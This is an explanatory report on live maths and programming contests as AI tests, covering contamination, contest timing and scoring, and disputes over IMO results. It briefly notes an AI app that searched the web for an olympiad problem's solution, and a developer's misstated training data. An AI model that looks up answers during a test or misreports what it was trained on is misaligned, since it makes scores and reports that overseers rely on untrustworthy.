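# Live human competitions as tests of AI capability

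## How the contests work and why new problems matter

Several student competitions now serve as tests of artificial intelligence. The best known is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly exam for school pupils from around the world. Others, such as the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), set programming problems. AI developers give their systems the contestants' problems and compare the scores. The systems have improved quickly. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) that a Google system solved four of the six IMO problems in 2024, taking two to three days, and that Google and OpenAI models reached gold-medal scores in 2025. In July 2026, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored full marks, as did seven of the 666 human contestants.

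These contests are useful as tests of AI largely because they set new problems every year and release them on a date known in advance. Most tests of AI are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers reuse on successive models. A benchmark becomes less useful once its questions and answers are online, because developers train their next models on text from the web, and a higher score may then reflect memory instead of skill. Contests also provide a human baseline, the scores of human contestants on the same problems.

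### What contamination is

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks drawn from public software projects, shows how a fixed test can become less useful over time. The model reads a description of a fault and writes a change to the code, and hidden tests decide whether the change works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it a year and a half later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks. In one case Google's model needed only the task's identifier. In another task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem statement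 never mentioned, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly placed that parameter in a later release of the software in its written reasoning. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the test, which it compared to students seeing exam questions beforehand.

Contamination occurs when test problems, their answers or close copies appear in a model's training data or in material the model can look up.

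The effect of training-data contamination on scores is easiest to see when researchers cause it on purpose. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text containing from zero to 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around a hundred copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero. The models had memorised particular texts without learning any mathematics they could apply to other problems.

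The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and it is not obvious how the results scale up. Bigger models gained more from the same number of copies, but further training on fresh text weakened the effect. The experiment shows what contamination does, but not how many points it adds to a leading model's score.

*Search-time contamination*, which requires no training, happens when an AI agent with web access finds the test question or its answer while taking the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found some of it in every benchmark examined, and nearly a quarter of the questions in one older medical set had answers that could be retrieved from the web. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the word contamination more loosely, applying it to a benchmark that developers have tuned their methods against for so long that the methods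 fit that one test. It warns that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

One remedy is to keep the questions secret. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, object that outsiders cannot check results on a private test, that its owners may give only some companies access, and that good questions are expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known private set, needed a prize pool of $500,000 to attract them. Their own project, MathArena, runs models on problems from recurring mathematics contests as soon as the problems appear. The contest organisers have already paid for the problems and vetted them for originality. However, MathArena cannot keep the problems fresh for long. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that web scraping quickly spreads any new test across code repositories, forums and derived datasets,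 after which developers struggle to keep it out of training data.

### The order of events in a live test

A live contest test means running an AI system on a human contest's problems during the contest or soon after, before the problems can enter training data. Its validity depends on four events happening in this order: the developer freezes the model, the organisers release the problems, the system submits its answers, and the solutions become public. If the developer is still training the model after the release, the problems may enter the training data. If solutions are circulating before the system submits its answers, a system with web access may find them. In July 2025 a user in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, the record of a forum for people who write computer-checkable proofs, reported that when asked to solve an olympiad problem, the app for xAI's model Grok 4 searched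 online for the problem and its solution.

The contests keep their problems secret before release, for reasons unrelated to AI. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), countries propose problems that should be new and not already suggested for or used in another mathematics competition. National team leaders see the shortlist only when they arrive, which in 2026 was five days before the first paper, and they may not communicate with their contestants until the second paper is over. The shortlist stays confidential until the end of the following year's olympiad. The IOI imposes a similar quarantine on anyone who has seen its tasks.

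The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI, 2026), a younger contest, has the clearest written procedure for testing AI models. It opened a separate track for them alongside its student competition. Companies had to register their models by 15 July, and the first round took place on 4 August. The companies received the tasks when the matching student round began and had six hours for each set of three. People could start the run and restart a failed service, but they could not correct, debug or improve the answers. The organisers promised to publish the tasks within six weeks of the contest. The rules do not explicitly ban further training between registration and the first round, but the six-hour window largely makes up for that because it leaves little time to retrain a model on tasks that have no public solutions yet.

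Other live tests meet the conditions less neatly. AFP reported that companies at the 2026 IMO received the problems only after the contestants had finished the exam, and then had to submit within a time limit. Xiaohongshu stated that its rules for the run allowed no human intervention, but outsiders have to take the company's word for this. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes a run by the chip maker NVIDIA during the 2026 IOI, before the tasks were public and under the contestants' limits on time and internet access. The timing is close to ideal, but the IOI did not supervise the run, so NVIDIA calls the result unofficial. MathArena tests models after the problems are public and puts a warning sign beside any model released after the contest.

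The IMO Grand Challenge, a plan for an AI system to win an IMO gold medal, is the strictest proposal and one of the oldest. It would have required the developer to release the system as open-source software before the first day of the olympiad and to run it without internet access. Anyone could then have confirmed that the model was frozen before the contest began. A company that enters an unreleased model, as the IOAI rules allow, cannot offer this proof.

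A newly published problem can still closely resemble an old one. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that recent publication alone does not make a test set clean.

### Formats and scoring

The IMO consists of two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a time limit of four and a half hours. Contestants are under 20, work alone, and may use writing and drawing instruments but no calculators, computers or books. They write out full solutions, and each problem earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. The markers settle the scores with each country's team leaders in a process called coordination.

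IMO medals depend on rank. The regulations normally cap the number of medals at half the number of contestants and divide gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore wins gold, or around 55 in a field of 666. The score needed for gold changes from year to year with the difficulty of the paper and the strength of the field, so an AI system "at gold-medal level" is one that scored at least the jury's gold cutoff for human contestants that year. The label gives little indication of how far above the cutoff the system scored.

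The IOI is also an individual contest for school pupils. Contestants get three tasks on each of two days, with five hours a day. Each task is worth 100 points, for a total of 600. Contestants write programs in C++, and a grading system runs each program against hidden test cases under limits on time and memory. Every task is split into subtasks, which might ask for the same thing on smaller or simpler inputs. A submission's score on a subtask is normally its lowest score on any of that subtask's test cases, and the contestant keeps the best score for each subtask across all submissions. In an example from the 2026 IOI rules, one program earns 30 points on the first subtask and 10 on the second, another earns 0 and 40, and the contestant ends up with 70. Contestants can make up to 50 submissions per task. Gold again goes to about the top twelfth, and the cutoff fell from 438.3 points in 2025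 to 361.12 in 2026.

The ICPC World Finals is for university students, who compete in teams of three that each share one computer for five hours. Recent finals have had ten or more problems, and the 2025 final had twelve. Judges either accept or reject each program, with no partial credit. Teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve, with ties broken by lowest total time. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 penalty minutes for every earlier rejection on that problem (programs that fail to compile carry no penalty). For example, a team that solves a problem in minute 100 after two rejected attempts adds 140 minutes to its total. Rejected attempts on a problem the team never solves add nothing.

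An ICPC gold medal is also much scarcer than an IMO or IOI gold. Under the 2026 ICPC rules, only the top four teams win gold in a final for up to 140 universities, all of which have come through regional rounds. Lower medals are a less consistent measure because the cutoffs can change. Bronze stopped at twelfth place in 2025, as Ficek and colleagues note, but extends to twentieth under the 2026 rules.

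| Contest | Contestants | Problems and time | Scoring | Gold | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | Individual school pupils | 6, in two sessions of 4.5 hours | 0–7 points each, total 42 | About the top twelfth | Written proof |
| IOI | Individual school pupils | 6, in two sessions of 5 hours | 0–100 points each by subtask, total 600 | About the top twelfth | Code |
| ICPC World Finals | University teams of three | 12 in 2025, in one session of 5 hours | Solved or not; time breaks ties | Top four teams | Code |

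AtCoder is a Japanese website that holds regular online programming contests. Most of them set problems with exact right answers. In its heuristic contests, entrants look for the best solution they can find to a problem that nobody can solve perfectly in the time allowed.

Codeforces is a website that holds frequent programming contests open to anyone. It gives each regular contestant a rating that rises and falls with their results, and AI developers often quote an equivalent rating for their models.

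The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, which started in November 2023, is a competition for AI systems rather than people. Half of its $10 million fund is reserved for the first publicly shared model to perform at IMO gold-medal standard in an approved competition.

### Three kinds of answer

In a final-answer contest, the entrant submits only a number or a formula. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for example, every answer is a whole number. A program can mark such a contest in seconds, so people seldom argue about the score, but on a set of 30 questions, one misread answer shifts the result by more than three percentage points. Balunovic and colleagues wrote their own software to read the answers, had a language model check them as well, and inspected by hand every case where the two disagreed. A final answer doesn't show how the system reached it. The system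 may have tried every possibility, or spotted a pattern and guessed. Good problem-setters can make these shortcuts harder. A contributor to the Lean community's forum remarked that in the AIMO Prize even getting the right answer is meant to be difficult, unlike in problems where a guess has a fair chance of being correct.

Guessing doesn't work in a proof contest such as the IMO, because the marks are for the argument, but the marking itself can be disputed. A marker has to decide whether a gap in a proof loses one point or six, and contests typically keep their marking schemes private. When Balunovic and colleagues marked model proofs themselves, expert graders first had to write a scheme meant to resemble the official one, and two judges then scored each anonymised solution. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the same project, describes having official juries mark the solutions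 instead. The jury of the Miklós Schweitzer competition, an undergraduate contest, marked one set of solutions without knowing that an AI system had written them. The official jury of the Putnam competition, a university contest in the United States, marked six sets knowing that they were AI-written. Blind marking seems clearly preferable, since a jury that expects a machine may mark more harshly or more generously.

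Software can mark an AI system's proof by checking every step if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. The IMO Grand Challenge planned to accept only formal proofs and give no partial credit. But these are much harder for language models to produce, and *Beyond Benchmarks* cites recent systems that cost more than $50 per problem.

Programming contests let a computer do the marking by running each submission against hidden tests, so the marking is only as fair as the tests. When OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including many tests that rejected correct code. It recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. The big contests take more care. ICPC judges solve every problem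 beforehand in at least two different groups of programming languages. The IOI releases its test cases after each day so that team leaders can check the grades and appeal, and a successful appeal can lead to new scores for everyone.

With code, the argument is more about how the system got its score than whether the score is right. The IOI grader reports a score for every subtask after each submission, so a contestant, human or machine, can revise and try again. The limit of 50 applies only to submissions, so a system may write and discard thousands of programs before it submits the first one.

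## Three views of what a contest result shows

Whether a system that discards thousands of programs before submitting one has earned its medal depends on what the medal is meant to measure. People disagreed about this most sharply in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had scored 35 of the 42 points on that year's IMO problems, exactly the gold cutoff. Some saw the scores as about the best public evidence of the models' abilities that anyone could hope for. Others refused to compare the scores with anything until someone outside the companies had set the conditions and checked the answers. A third group, many of them mathematicians, accepted the scores but doubted that they showed much beyond skill at olympiad problems. Several people held more than one of these views. Nearly all the statements below date from 2025, and later sections test them.

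### New problems and a human yardstick

Balunovic and colleagues, who run MathArena, argue for contests partly by rejecting three alternatives: old public problems, private problems, and old problems with the numbers or wording changed. An altered problem can still be solved with the same reasoning as the original, so a model that has learned the original keeps some of its advantage, whereas a new contest problem should require a new idea.

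The method is also cheap. The experiments in their paper used 162 contest problems from seven sets and more than 50 models, and cost about $2,000 in fees to model providers. They also publish the code, the data and the models' answers, so anyone who distrusts a score can read what the model wrote.

The human baseline shows how hard the test was. On the 2025 AIME, the figure for the top 1% of human entrants was 84.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.0%. At HMMT, a university-run tournament, the figure for the top 1% was 66.8%, and GPT-5 scored 88.3%. Human scores also help distinguish progress in AI from an easier paper, because contestants at a given rank will score higher too if this year's paper is easier than last year's.

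Contests contain very few problems, but Balunovic and colleagues argue that people have long relied on small contests to judge human ability. They also found that models ranked in much the same order on AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, another university tournament, with rank correlations above 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. They concede that the uncertainty is wider for a six-problem proof contest, and that few annual contests are hard enough to challenge the best models. In 2025 they expected final-answer contests to become saturated, possibly as early as 2026, meaning that leading systems would all score near the maximum and the contests would no longer separate them. They propose moving on to harder contests. Proof contests still left plenty of room for improvement at the time. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% across four final-answer contests, but scored only 16 out of 42 points in MathArena's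 own test on the 2025 IMO, three short of a bronze medal.

Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's IMO effort, had a different reason for taking the olympiad seriously. He ranked mathematics tests by how long the best human solvers take per problem. His rough figures were 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, one minute for MATH, ten minutes for AIME and 100 minutes for the IMO, where the exam's time limit allows about 90 minutes a problem. Wei argued that AI systems had climbed this scale within a few years, and that olympiad problems demand more sustained creative thinking than the earlier benchmarks. The speed had surprised him. In 2021 his doctoral adviser asked him to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. He predicted a score of 30% on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

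Wei also stressed that the answers were proofs. When a problem has a single final answer, developers can train a model by automatically rewarding correct answers, but a proof several pages long in ordinary prose is much harder to reward this way. OpenAI reported that it overcame this difficulty with general-purpose training methods, without building a model specifically for the IMO. Wei's colleague Noam Brown contrasted this with earlier AI successes at Go and poker, where researchers spent years on a system that mastered one game and did little else.

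If OpenAI's description is right, an olympiad score is some evidence about general reasoning ability. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Asher (2025) went much further. He expected the same general method to help people at the frontier of mathematics, and thought a model this strong could soon start doing research on its own once connected to Lean.

### Who set the conditions

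Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, set out his objection in a three-part post on Mastodon just after the 2025 contest. He began by arguing that the capability of current AI can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help a tool receives and on how people report its results. He therefore denied that capability is a "singular quantity", though people often treat it as one when they ask whether a task is within reach of today's tools.

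Tao then asked his readers to imagine changing the rules for a human team. Each country enters six students, and their team leader, often a professional mathematician, argues for their marks afterwards but plays no part in the exam. Tao listed ways the leader might bend the usual rules. He wrote only about students, but each example has a counterpart in how a company might run an AI system.

| What the team leader does | A counterpart in an AI run |
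|---|---|
| Gives the students days for each question, or puts them in an imaginary machine where months pass during the exam | A longer run, or far more processors during a short one |
| Rewrites the questions in a form the students find easier | Staff translate the problems into a formal language |
| Allows calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet | The model has access to the same tools |
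| Lets all six students work on one problem together and share their dead ends | Many copies of the model exchange partial results |
| Suggests good approaches and steers students away from bad ones | Staff put hints in the instructions or step in during the run |
| Collects six solutions and submits only the best | The system makes many attempts, and software or staff choose one |
| Withdraws the team silently if no solution is good enough | The company never announces a poor result |

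The students still produce the solutions themselves in every version, but Tao thought that a student or team who might not consistently reach bronze under the real rules could reliably reach gold under some of the altered ones.

Suppose each of the six students has a 20% chance of solving a certain problem, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. A leader who can recognise a correct solution would therefore submit one about 74% of the time, compared with 20% for a student working alone. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, made a similar comparison in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* (Scientific American, August 2025). She wrote that models often generate several solutions and grade them to find the strongest, and that human contestants would probably score higher too if they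 could pool their work like that.

Tao returned to the subject later in July with an example about cost. Suppose an AI tool uses $1,000 of computing on each attempt at an olympiad problem and succeeds 20% of the time. If the attempts are independent, it needs five on average, so the average cost of a solution is $5,000. Someone who hears only about the successful attempt will think it is $1,000. The true cost is higher still if checking the attempts is expensive, or if the tool tends to keep failing on a problem it has failed once.

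He concluded from the olympiad comparison that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and human contestants, unless they come from a controlled test whose method the competing teams did not choose. He also declined to comment on any self-reported contest result whose method the developer had not disclosed before the competition, adding that he had no particular company in mind. Disclosure beforehand matters because a developer who describes the method afterwards can report just the set-up that did best, or report nothing if none did well.

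Others had asked for something similar before the contest began. In June 2025 Joseph Myers, an IMO coordinator (one of the people who mark the scripts), proposed on the Lean forum that the coordinators who had marked students' work on a problem should also mark the AI attempts at it. He also proposed that if a system made many attempts, the system itself should select which to submit, within a limit on length, instead of its developers picking the best of a hundred. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, agreed. He added that companies entering formal proofs could choose how to state each problem in Lean, and might privately try several versions to find one that suited their system.

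IMO coordinators marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own and announced the result early, which started a dispute described in a later section. Official marking answers only part of Tao's objection, because an expert can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing what resources or help went into it. Scientific American reported that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, the computing power they used, whether people had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced.

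Admirers of the 2025 results replied that most school pupils would still score nothing at the IMO with almost all of Tao's concessions in force, so the concessions cannot by themselves explain a gold-medal score. It also seemed odd to them to treat running many copies of a model at once as cheating, since a company can do the same in ordinary work. On this argument, the conditions matter a great deal when comparing two systems, but much less when deciding whether machines can do olympiad mathematics at all.

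### Hours against months

Even a perfectly run contest would not show how far its result extends beyond the contest. In a post reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called an AI gold medal at the IMO "obviously immensely impressive" but noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while high-quality research takes months or years.

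Litt and Wei both measured difficulty by how long the work takes a person. Three months of full-time work is roughly 30,000 minutes, and a year is about 120,000. Each step on Wei's scale multiplies the time by ten, so research of that length is two and a half to three steps beyond the IMO. Someone impressed by how quickly AI had climbed the earlier steps might expect it to climb these as well.

But Litt thought there were other differences besides length. He tentatively listed several obstacles, including the difficulty of handling long contexts, planning over long periods and staying consistent, as well as unclear rewards and a shortage of training data. He thought many of these also stop AI from doing other jobs. He said some or all of them might soon be solved, or might have been solved already, and cautioned only against reading too much into recent progress.

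Buzzard wrote on the Lean forum that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there. He argued that olympiad problems can be solved with school techniques, whereas research can require a deep understanding of modern ideas. When experts say they cannot solve a problem in their own area, it is usually because they know that existing techniques are too weak, so a machine trained on everything people have written might be no better able to solve it. Buzzard did not predict whether AI would progress from olympiad problems to research. He called this a big open question and said he had so far seen no evidence of success.

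Another member of the forum, Andy Jiang, disagreed. He thought a gold medallist on call day and night could be quite useful to a mathematician, who sometimes needs to settle a small, self-contained question. Myers replied that research questions are often not so tidy. A mathematician looking for a lemma (a minor result needed for a larger proof) may have only a fuzzy idea of what it should be, and revises the lemma and the larger argument together until the lemma is both provable and useful. Contest setters, however, have already fixed the statement of the problem and know that it has a solution.

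Riehl made the same point about time, noting that a problem at the frontier can take nine years, while the olympiad takes nine hours. When she tried discussing mathematics with chatbots, they tended to be right about standard topics but subtly wrong at the cutting edge. Every model she asked made the same mistake about a technical point in her own field, category theory.

Marcus and Davis (2025) combine several of these doubts in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* Gary Marcus is a scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, and Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University who once came sixth in the USA Mathematical Olympiad. They called the results very impressive, but wrote that many leading mathematicians never excelled in contests and that many top IMO scorers became competent but unremarkable mathematicians. They said the skills that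 IMO problems test are sometimes useful in original research but "far from the most important".

Marcus and Davis also questioned OpenAI's claim to generality. Neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier ones, so outsiders had little reason to assume that the unknown techniques would work on other kinds of problem. OpenAI's model also wrote its proofs in a rough, fragmentary style quite unlike that of other language models, so Marcus and Davis suspected that it was not a standard language model and might not adapt to as many subjects. In the forum discussion that Asher began, Jiang added that general training methods can still produce a specialist. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, taught itself Go by a general method but could play only Go.

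Marcus and Davis also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that world-class AI mathematicians would exist within a year. By their count, an AI system had autonomously proved only one theorem of even middling importance, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. This part of their case soon looked dated. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that mathematicians were using AI to discover and prove new results.

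Not all mathematicians see contests and research as so far apart. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that competitions taught him the skill that has mattered most to him, staying with a problem for hours while almost certainly stuck. He was talking about people, though, and a machine that doesn't get discouraged may not need to learn this skill.

### Where the views part

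Five questions separate these positions, and the later sections take them up:

- Newness: is a problem that nobody has published before also new to a model that has trained on decades of similar ones?
- Marking: can a developer's own judges be trusted to mark its proofs, or does the score need the contest's markers?
- Resources: how much computing power, how many attempts and how much human help can a run involve before the comparison with a student stops making sense?
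- Information in one contest: how much can six problems reveal, especially in a year like 2025, when, as the research group Epoch AI (2025) noted, the IMO had one hard problem instead of the usual two?
- Carry-over: does a system that does well in contests also do well at research, software development or other work where nobody has prepared the question in advance?

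## Whether newly set problems are really new to a model

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for a particular problem, so most of the evidence about whether a problem is new to the model is indirect. Much of it comes from MathArena, which has tested the same models on old and new exams from the same contests.

### How MathArena runs a contest

Balunovic and colleagues start by choosing contests that are well regarded and hard enough to challenge current models. They drew their 162 problems from seven sources. Four final-answer contests supplied 130 problems: AIME, HMMT, CMIMC and BRUMO (a tournament at Brown University). Another 12 came from two proof contests, the IMO and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The last 20 came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program. They left out Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest aimed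 mainly at younger pupils, because models had already saturated it.

Team members copy each problem into a standard template and check it for typing errors. They run the models within hours of the contest, or a few days at most, using the settings each developer recommends. They test only models that could get the top score, the best score among models with downloadable weights, or the best score at their price.

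Each model answers each final-answer problem four times, and its score is the average across all attempts (120 on a 30-question paper). This estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. A model that solves a problem once in four attempts earns a quarter of a mark for it.

The software that reads the answers converts each one into a symbolic expression, so that 1/√3 and √3/3 count as the same number. It also flags very short outputs, which the provider may have cut off, and outputs where the right answer appears in the working but the software failed to extract it. People then check the flagged answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the software and the language model that double-checks it disagree on fewer than 1% of answers.

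### The 2024 and 2025 papers compared

Balunovic and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing each model's score on the 2024 AIME, which had been online for a year, with its score on the new 2025 AIME. The 2024 exam may have been easier, so they used human scores to adjust for difficulty. For example, if students at a certain rank scored 50% in 2024 and students at the same rank scored 40% in 2025, a model that scores 40% on the 2025 exam should get about 50% on the 2024 one. If it gets 65%, the difference in difficulty doesn't explain the extra 15 points.

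Many models did better on the 2024 AIME than this comparison predicted, often by 10% to 20%. The only extreme case the researchers name, Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B, beat the prediction by about 40%. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, probably because it is less famous and its problems are less likely to end up in training data.

The test can detect inflated scores but not what inflated them. AIME 2024 was a popular benchmark, and a developer who tries several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best AIME score will inflate that score even if the training data contain none of the problems. Human scores are also an imperfect guide to how hard a paper is for a model. Across the models in the study, average accuracy was 68.6% in number theory but only 48.8% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. A paper with more number theory might therefore be easier for models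 but no easier for students. This difference could explain part of a 10% gap but could hardly explain a 40% gap.

Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), a blog post from the week after the first of that year's two AIME papers, reported that the best models had done about as well as on the 2024 exam, which eased some of the blogger's worries about contamination. This is compatible with the finding of Balunovic and colleagues, because Lemmata compared the raw scores of a few leading models, whereas they adjusted for difficulty and looked at many more. They also concluded that reasoning models' performance on old contests carries over well to new ones. Contamination seems to have raised the 2024 scores of many models, but the better models could do most of the mathematics anyway.

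### What MathArena has found since

By May 2026 the final-answer contests were saturated, as the team had expected. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the 2026 HMMT, and 98% on the 2026 USAMO. The best model released before the 2025 USAMO had scored just under 5% on that contest. GPT-5.5 came out in April, after all three 2026 contests, so it may have trained on their problems. But GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, and it can hardly have had time to train on the problems because OpenAI released it in March, the same month as the contest.

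MathArena has stopped maintaining every test from its first paper except Project Euler. To find something harder, the team searched the 2025 contests for problems that four leading models had each failed four times. Half of the 24 candidates were faulty, and the other 12 became a set called Apex. The best score on Apex had reached 80% by May 2026. By then its problems had been public for most of a year or longer, so Apex carries the same risk of contamination as any other fixed benchmark. AIME 2025 now carries that risk too. UK Government BEIS's *AIME 2025*, a page in a public collection of AI tests, offers it as a standard benchmark alongside the 2024 and 2026 exams.

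MathArena's ArXivMath test takes new questions from mathematics papers posted online in the previous month. A language model drafts about 200 questions a month from the papers' abstracts, and automatic filters and human reviewers cut these to around 30. One filter removes questions whose answers a reader could guess from earlier work. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on the questions from the first four months of 2026. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark scores, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 91% on the June edition, which had 49 questions. The questions change every month, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but this test too may soon become too easy for the best models. It has no human baseline, because no group of people has sat it under exam conditions.

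### Copies, searches and late releases

A problem that is new to the contest may already be online in another form. Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 AIME and HMMT problems. They found similar problems online for eight of the 30 AIME questions and one of the 30 from HMMT.

The first AIME question asked for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, those two numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and a question on Quora asks in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, so the only bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49, and the answer is 70. Other matches were looser. The match for the seventeenth question, also about divisibility, used different expressions and shared only the method.

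Eight questions are worth 27 percentage points on a 30-question paper, so copies of them could in principle raise a model's score a great deal. Balunovic and colleagues thought the copies had not affected the overall results, because most of the eight questions were easy. Researchers can search for each problem online and recalculate the scores without the matches, but this would miss any private problems that a developer had bought or commissioned.

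Another check is to change the problem, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with MATH. If 97 becomes 87 in the AIME question, b + 7 must divide 49 and the answer becomes 42. A model that still answers 70 has probably memorised the original. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes tests that cut a problem short and check whether a model can write the missing part, or even answer the problem. Either would be hard without having seen the problem before. The study looked into reports that Qwen2.5, another family of models from Alibaba, improved at mathematics even when its training rewarded random or wrong answers. Other model families often did not show the same gains, and the study found that training on huge amounts of web text had left Qwen2.5 vulnerable to contamination on well-known benchmarks.

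Developers can run such checks too. *Benchmark Contamination*, by hugobowne, summarises part of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. According to the summary, Anthropic accepts that some test material will get past its filters, and it writes new, equally hard versions of the questions where it can. For programming tasks, it has a Claude model compare each answer with the reference solution and estimate the probability that the tested model had memorised it.

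Web access during the run is easier to control. When the software company Cline tested models on the 2026 IMO problems (*DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, 2026), it told them not to use the internet, gave them no tool except one for submitting a solution, and checked the records of each run for signs of browsing. A model may ignore an instruction, so withholding the tools is much stronger protection, and the records let someone else confirm that it worked. MathArena also bars web search from ArXivMath, where the source papers are online. The organisers of the 2025 Putnam and Miklós Schweitzer competitions gave MathArena the problems at the time of the contest, which left little time for solutions to spread.

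A model released after a contest may have trained on its problems. Readers can check for this risk by comparing the release and contest dates, as MathArena does for its warning signs. GPT-5 outscored the top 1% of human entrants on both AIME and HMMT, but it came out in August 2025, six months after both contests. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini came out on 31 January, just before them. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 86.7% on AIME and 67.5% on HMMT, slightly above the top 1% of entrants on both. So a model that could not have trained on the problems was already about level with the best students. Contamination could have contributed only to GPT-5's further gains of about eight points on AIME and 21 on HMMT.

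Counting a problem as new only if it was set after a model's release is a cautious test, because developers stop collecting training data some time before release. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), a commentary on an Anthropic model released in May 2026, reports that the model scored 96.7 on the 2026 USAMO, up from 69.3 for its predecessor. The exam opened on 21 March, before the model's release but after its stated training cutoff, and the commentary concludes that this rules out contamination. That conclusion holds if the cutoff is accurate and covers every stage of training, but outsiders have to trust the developer on both points.

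Developers can misreport what a model was trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the only puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, in the model's training data were the public training puzzles. Anthropic issued a correction on the day of release, explaining that the data had also included the public test puzzles. It replaced a chart of scores on those puzzles with scores from a separate set it had not used in training.

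Even when a model is tested only a few days after a contest, there is a small chance that it has already been trained on the problems. Balunovic and colleagues concede that a company could in theory update a closed model with the new problems before the test, but think training takes too long for this to happen in practice. They made this argument in 2025, and it would weaken if training became faster.

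### The Korean entrance exam

A leak before the exam is the hardest problem to detect afterwards. A model that does far better on one new paper than on others of similar difficulty may have seen leaked questions, but a lucky choice of topics could also explain the result. Preventing leaks is more reliable than detecting them, and few exams go as far to prevent them as South Korea's national university entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT). The people who write and review its questions live in isolation for about 40 days beforehand, without electronic devices or outside contact.

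In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on the exam's mathematics section. The exam is named for the year in which successful candidates start university. The questions appeared on the official website at 14:10, and within two hours the researchers had copied out all 46 and begun testing. Each student answers only 30 questions, 22 common ones and eight from one of three optional subjects, but the models answered all 46.

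The researchers also gave the models the questions as text, as images, or as text with the figures attached, with instructions in Korean or English. Models in the GPT-5 family got perfect scores, but only with some combinations of format and language. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3 235B scored above 97 out of 100. A much smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, scored 95.7 for about one cent. Text worked better than images throughout. When the researchers raised the amount of reasoning in the GPT-5 experiments, the score rose from 82.6 to 100 and the amount of text the model generated at least quadrupled.

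The timing and secrecy make it very unlikely that any of the models had trained on this exam paper. Pyeon and colleagues also say that no model could have trained on similar problems, which doesn't follow. The exam has had the same structure since 2022, down to the type of question and number of marks at each position on the paper. A model trained on earlier papers has therefore been trained on the same types of question, much as students practise them when they revise for the exam.

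### Memory and practice

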